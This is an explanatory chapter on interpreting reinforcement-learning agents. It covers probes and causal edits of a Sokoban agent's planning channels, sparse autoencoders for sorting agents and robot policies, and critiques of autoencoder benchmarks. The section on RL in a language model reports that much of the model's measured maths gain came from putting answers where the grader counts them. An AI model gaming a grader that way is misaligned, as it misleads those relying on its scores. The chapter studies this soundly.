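A developer who wants to know whether the lander's network keeps track of an imminent touchdown can use *probing*. The developer records the 64 outputs of a hidden layer during many landings, marks the moments shortly before a leg touches the ground, and fits a linear formula that predicts these marks from the 64 outputs. If the formula works on new landings, the layer contains the information. As a control, the developer should fit the same kind of formula to the network's eight inputs, because the formula may be computing the answer itself.

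Even a successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To test that, the developer has to interfere with the network. *Ablation* means switching off a part, for example by setting its output to zero, and measuring how much worse the agent does. In a *causal intervention*, the developer sets the part to a chosen value. For example, the developer could insert the "touchdown" pattern while the craft is still high. If the agent then cuts its engine, the pattern affects its decisions in the way the label suggests.

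### A plan in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) agents play it well even though they are *model-free*, meaning they have no built-in way to predict what their actions will lead to. They also solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests that they use the extra time to plan.

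The agent's network has a memory with three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates all three layers three times before each move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed this memory for a plan. For every square, their probes predicted which side the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They could only label the squares after each episode had ended, so they ran 3,000 episodes and worked backwards.

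A probe takes the 32 numbers at one square, $g$, and gives each answer $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights. The whole probe has only 160 weights, which makes it unlikely that it plans the route itself. Probes that received the picture of the board instead of the memory did far worse.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from both ends, and some that ran into an obstacle were replaced by longer routes. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra updates this allowed.

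The researchers also used the same weights to edit the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. They added $w_{\text{never}}$ to the memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. With this edit, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. In 200 other levels, a similar edit made it push a box along a longer route in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases.

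Random weights of a similar size also made the agent take the long way to the boxes about 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across random sets. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the memory along the short way, but the trained weights worked much more often and more reliably.

### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe combines 32 numbers, and it may give weight to some that only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI instead looked for the plan in individual numbers. They studied a DRC agent trained for 2 billion steps with an actor-critic algorithm.

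Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one value for every square of the board. The network has 96 channels, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand. In one channel, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

| Type of channel | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will step in one direction |
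| Combined path | 29 | Planned movements in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the positions of the targets |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three types make up the 59 *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square, one for now and one for later.

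To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of chosen channels at each step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This removed the channels' memory of earlier plans. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

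Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to change the agent's next move. Over 10,000 recorded steps, edits to the box and agent movement channels succeeded 88.1% of the time. Edits made with probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement. They attribute the lower scores to the probes putting weight on channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect the agent.

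### How the network builds and discards a route

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could interpret the weights connecting those channels. These weights form *kernels*, small grids that the network uses to do the same calculation at every square.

In a simplified example, a corridor has six squares, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, and every value is 0 or 1. One set of kernels detects the objects and starts the plan at both ends. The "push right" channel gets a 1 at square 2, where the box is, and a 1 at square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. A forward kernel then copies each 1 to the square on its right, and a backward kernel copies each 1 to the square on its left. After one update, squares 3 and 4 also hold a 1, joining the two segments. Other weights subtract from the values beyond the ends, which stops the plan from running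 past the box or the target.

To turn a corner, the network uses kernels that pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so the network extends a route straight ahead until something blocks it. If the channels for two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other and the stronger one stays active.

The network handles dead ends with the same mechanism. A wall puts a negative value into the channel, and the kernels carry it back along the route that led there. The route fades, and a weaker alternative can replace it. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a planned step had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The change prevented the fading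 in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels but only 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

This account refers to the weights, which are the same for every board, so researchers can use it to predict what will happen on boards the agent has never seen. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards. On much larger boards, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the researchers reasoned that the kernels were too weak to carry a plan further. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved a 40-by-40 version of a level it had failed at 30 by 30. Larger factors could make the plan get stuck in a loop.

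The analysis also found a mismatch between the reward and what the network computes. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so it should choose short routes, but the path channels don't record length. The network usually chooses short routes anyway because their two ends meet sooner. When the researchers put two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. The mismatch does little harm in Sokoban, and someone who looked only at the agent's scores would probably never notice it.

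### What made this possible

Sokoban and DRC suit each other unusually well. The game takes place on a grid, and the network's layers keep the same grid, so researchers can overlay a channel on the board and compare the two. Bush and colleagues could also guess in advance which concepts a planner would need. Taufeeque and colleagues could build on these results and on earlier studies of the same type of network, but they still had to inspect every channel.

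Even so, the description is incomplete. It doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels may matter little, but the 10.5% cut shows that the channels outside the plan contribute. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other kinds of network, or the same network on another game, may learn a different algorithm. However, Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man.

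### Sparse autoencoders

Most networks have no grid to compare with a board, and because of superposition a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these things. It takes the list $x$ of a layer's outputs and turns it into a longer list $f$, then rebuilds $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \max(0,\, Wx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

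Each entry $f_i$ says how strongly one direction $d_i$ is present in the layer. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term favors an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, so that only a few directions account for any one moment. Researchers call the entries *features* and hope that each corresponds to one thing the network represents. They name a feature by looking at the moments when it is strongest. They can then test the name by forcing the feature to a high value, called *clamping* or *steering*, or by setting it to zero.

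*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a small agent already trained with A2C. The agent sorts nine shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and is told only whether each move was accepted. The rules assign every shape to different buckets, so one move is enough to tell which rule applies. One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the rules, and it was accepted about half the time. This fits a strategy of trying one rule and switching to the other if the move fails.

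Tan and colleagues also tested features that matched the agent's choice of shape or bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one such feature was active for every bucket choice and for 78.5% of shape choices. But they had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, and this training directly rewarded encoding the chosen bucket, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. They didn't clamp any features or compare them with single units.

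### Robot policies

The robot study by Ahmed and colleagues, which matched internal activity to labels such as "the gripper is about to close", used sparse autoencoders and tested them by clamping. The policies learned mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than by RL, but explaining their actions is the same problem because they are also large networks. In one policy, OpenVLA, clamping worked for 12 of 14 features that represented a direction of movement. The arm moved in the labelled direction in at most 25% of steps before clamping and at least 92% afterwards, while clamping random directions in the network's internal activity had little effect.

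The same test gave an unexpected result in another policy, π0.5. One feature was labelled as movement in a particular direction along an axis, and this label correctly predicted the arm's movement in new recordings. But clamping the feature to a high value drove the arm the opposite way, reducing the share of steps in the labelled direction from 36% to 6%. Someone relying on the recordings alone would have predicted the wrong effect.

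Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to raise an alarm when an attempt was going wrong, and compared this with an alarm that used the layer's full activity. They scored each alarm by how often it rated a failed attempt as more alarming than a successful one. On π0.5 in simulation the scores were nearly the same, at 0.991 and 0.988, but the named features gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the full activity. The alarm based on named features also comes with a reason, for example that the policy was about to close the gripper while the feature for "near the bowl" was still off.

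A language model turned the record of active features into a short diagnosis, but it identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the problem seems to be what the features cover. On a physical robot, the main alarms did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds.

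It is hard to decide which of thousands of features to test. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) based the choice on the robot's movements. A program finds the points where the arm's path changes, groups similar ones into events such as grasping or releasing, and looks for features whose activity changes at those events. The researchers then set one feature at a time to zero and measured how often the robot still completed its task. For π0.5, the table shows results for the first layer of the part that produces the movements.

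| How they chose the feature | Success, OpenVLA | Success, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No feature changed | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Activity changes at events | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| High activity around events | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| High activity throughout the task | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| At random | 68.7% | 95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the events clearly helped find features that matter. In π0.5, every kind of strongly active feature was essential, so the method couldn't single out the ones tied to events. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and language, removing a single feature hardly changed anything.

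Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In one layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the output, but the success rate still fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA builds each action from seven choices, each among 256 possible values, so a small error can shift a choice, and the errors add up as the robot moves. In their other tests, the researchers therefore kept the original output and added only the difference made by changing a feature.

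Success rates can miss subtler effects. Strengthening one π0.5 feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, but it still completed all 30 attempts. That feature came from the random group, which again suggests that the selection method misses features that matter on π0.5.

### What RL changes in a language model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare a language model before, during and after RL. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems for 600 steps with GRPO, a relative of PPO. It earned a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required marker. The researchers trained a single autoencoder on data from all 13 saved versions of the model, because separate autoencoders for each stage would have produced features that don't correspond.

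The changes were small and mostly close to the output. RL strengthened features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, and weakened features for the objects and units in the problems. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the original model's activity without changing its weights.

| Model | Correct, with the marker | Correct, with or without it | Uses the marker |
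|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The added directions reproduced the effect of RL on this test. According to the paper's abstract, they recover about 80% of the gain, but by these figures they recovered all of it. Most of the apparent progress in mathematics came from the model putting answers where the grader would count them. Doubling the strength of the added directions ruined the model's performance, leaving no correct answers in the marker.

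RL improved more than the model's formatting, since the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further training steps. The researchers also found a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. However, forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model recovered only 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had added in that test. After RL, the model kept these features active throughout its answer, and activating them by a fixed amount evidently doesn't reproduce that.

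Du and colleagues looked at 29 problems that a related model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could already solve each problem at least once in 64 tries, so RL had made existing solutions more likely. These are small models, and the causal tests were inconclusive for versions with 3 and 7 billion weights. The autoencoder also left about 52% of the variation in the layer unexplained, so the results would miss any change RL made in that part.

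### Whether the features are real

A feature with a convincing name may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recounts several reasons for doubt, all from language models. Autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. Ordinary probes on a layer's full activity detected concepts better than probes on the features, and prompt instructions steered models better than clamping features did. A team at Google DeepMind also reported negative results on a safety-related task.

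*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions that kept a main component at its random starting values. If training finds the network's real features, the partly random versions should do much worse. But when probes could use five features at a time to detect a concept, the gap was only 3% to 8%.

Ahmed and colleagues' robot features passed some demanding controls. An autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA yielded no valid names, and neither did random directions in the trained policy. However, they didn't try a partly random autoencoder on the trained policy, the control that was so hard to outperform in language models.

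Researchers can't easily settle the matter by choosing better autoencoders, because the tests for comparing them are unreliable too. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of such tests. One removes the features tied to a category, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for that category lose more accuracy than probes for others. When it removed 50 features or more, the autoencoder's scores fell as it trained. Another removes features tied to a misleading cue and measures how much a probe's bias shrinks. When Chanin tried it on artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

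The other measures were better but noisy. When closely related designs were compared, the one that scored best on many measures changed with the training seed. The most reliable measure uses 113 datasets, up from five in an older version, and even it did not distinguish such designs well. This makes the clamping and removal experiments more valuable than benchmark scores, as long as the experiments include random features for comparison.

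### Readable as built or decoded afterwards

A person can read the next action directly from the four-leaf CartPole tree. The path channels show a Sokoban agent's likely route, but a person still has to run the network to be sure of its next move. In Lipton's terms, Taufeeque and colleagues have made the network partly decomposable, because many of its parts now have a known meaning, but no more simulatable than before.

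Decoding a network also takes far more work than reading a small tree, which takes minutes and no special training. For the Sokoban network, specialists examined 96 channels, worked out how their kernels interact and ran experiments to test each step. Sparse autoencoders automate part of the search, but someone still has to record the network's activity, supply labels and run the agent many times to check them. This effort can be worthwhile for a network that outperforms every readable policy available.

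Coverage matters most when a developer wants to rule something out. The CartPole tree's tests account for every action in every state. A partial account of a network can reveal a fault, as the planted routes did in Sokoban, but it can't show that there are no others, because the unexplained part may produce a behaviour that appears only in rare states.

Labels made for one trained network do not fit the network that a new training run produces. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC agents, trained with different seeds, and found the same kinds of path channels, kernels and competition between directions in each. The algorithm therefore carried over, but the researchers had to locate the channels again, and they wrote a program to do this. On the hand-labelled network, the program scored 73.7% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels for movement channels.

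There is less evidence for sparse autoencoders. Ahmed and colleagues found that two autoencoders with different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features. This is far more than the 30% reported for all features in language models, but both autoencoders were trained on the same OpenVLA policy. Du and colleagues compared models trained with four RL algorithms and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the changes in their features. Someone who retrains an agent can therefore use earlier findings as a guide to what to look for, but has to repeat the causal tests before relying on them. A retrained decision tree may also be completely different from the old one, but anyone can read the new one directly.
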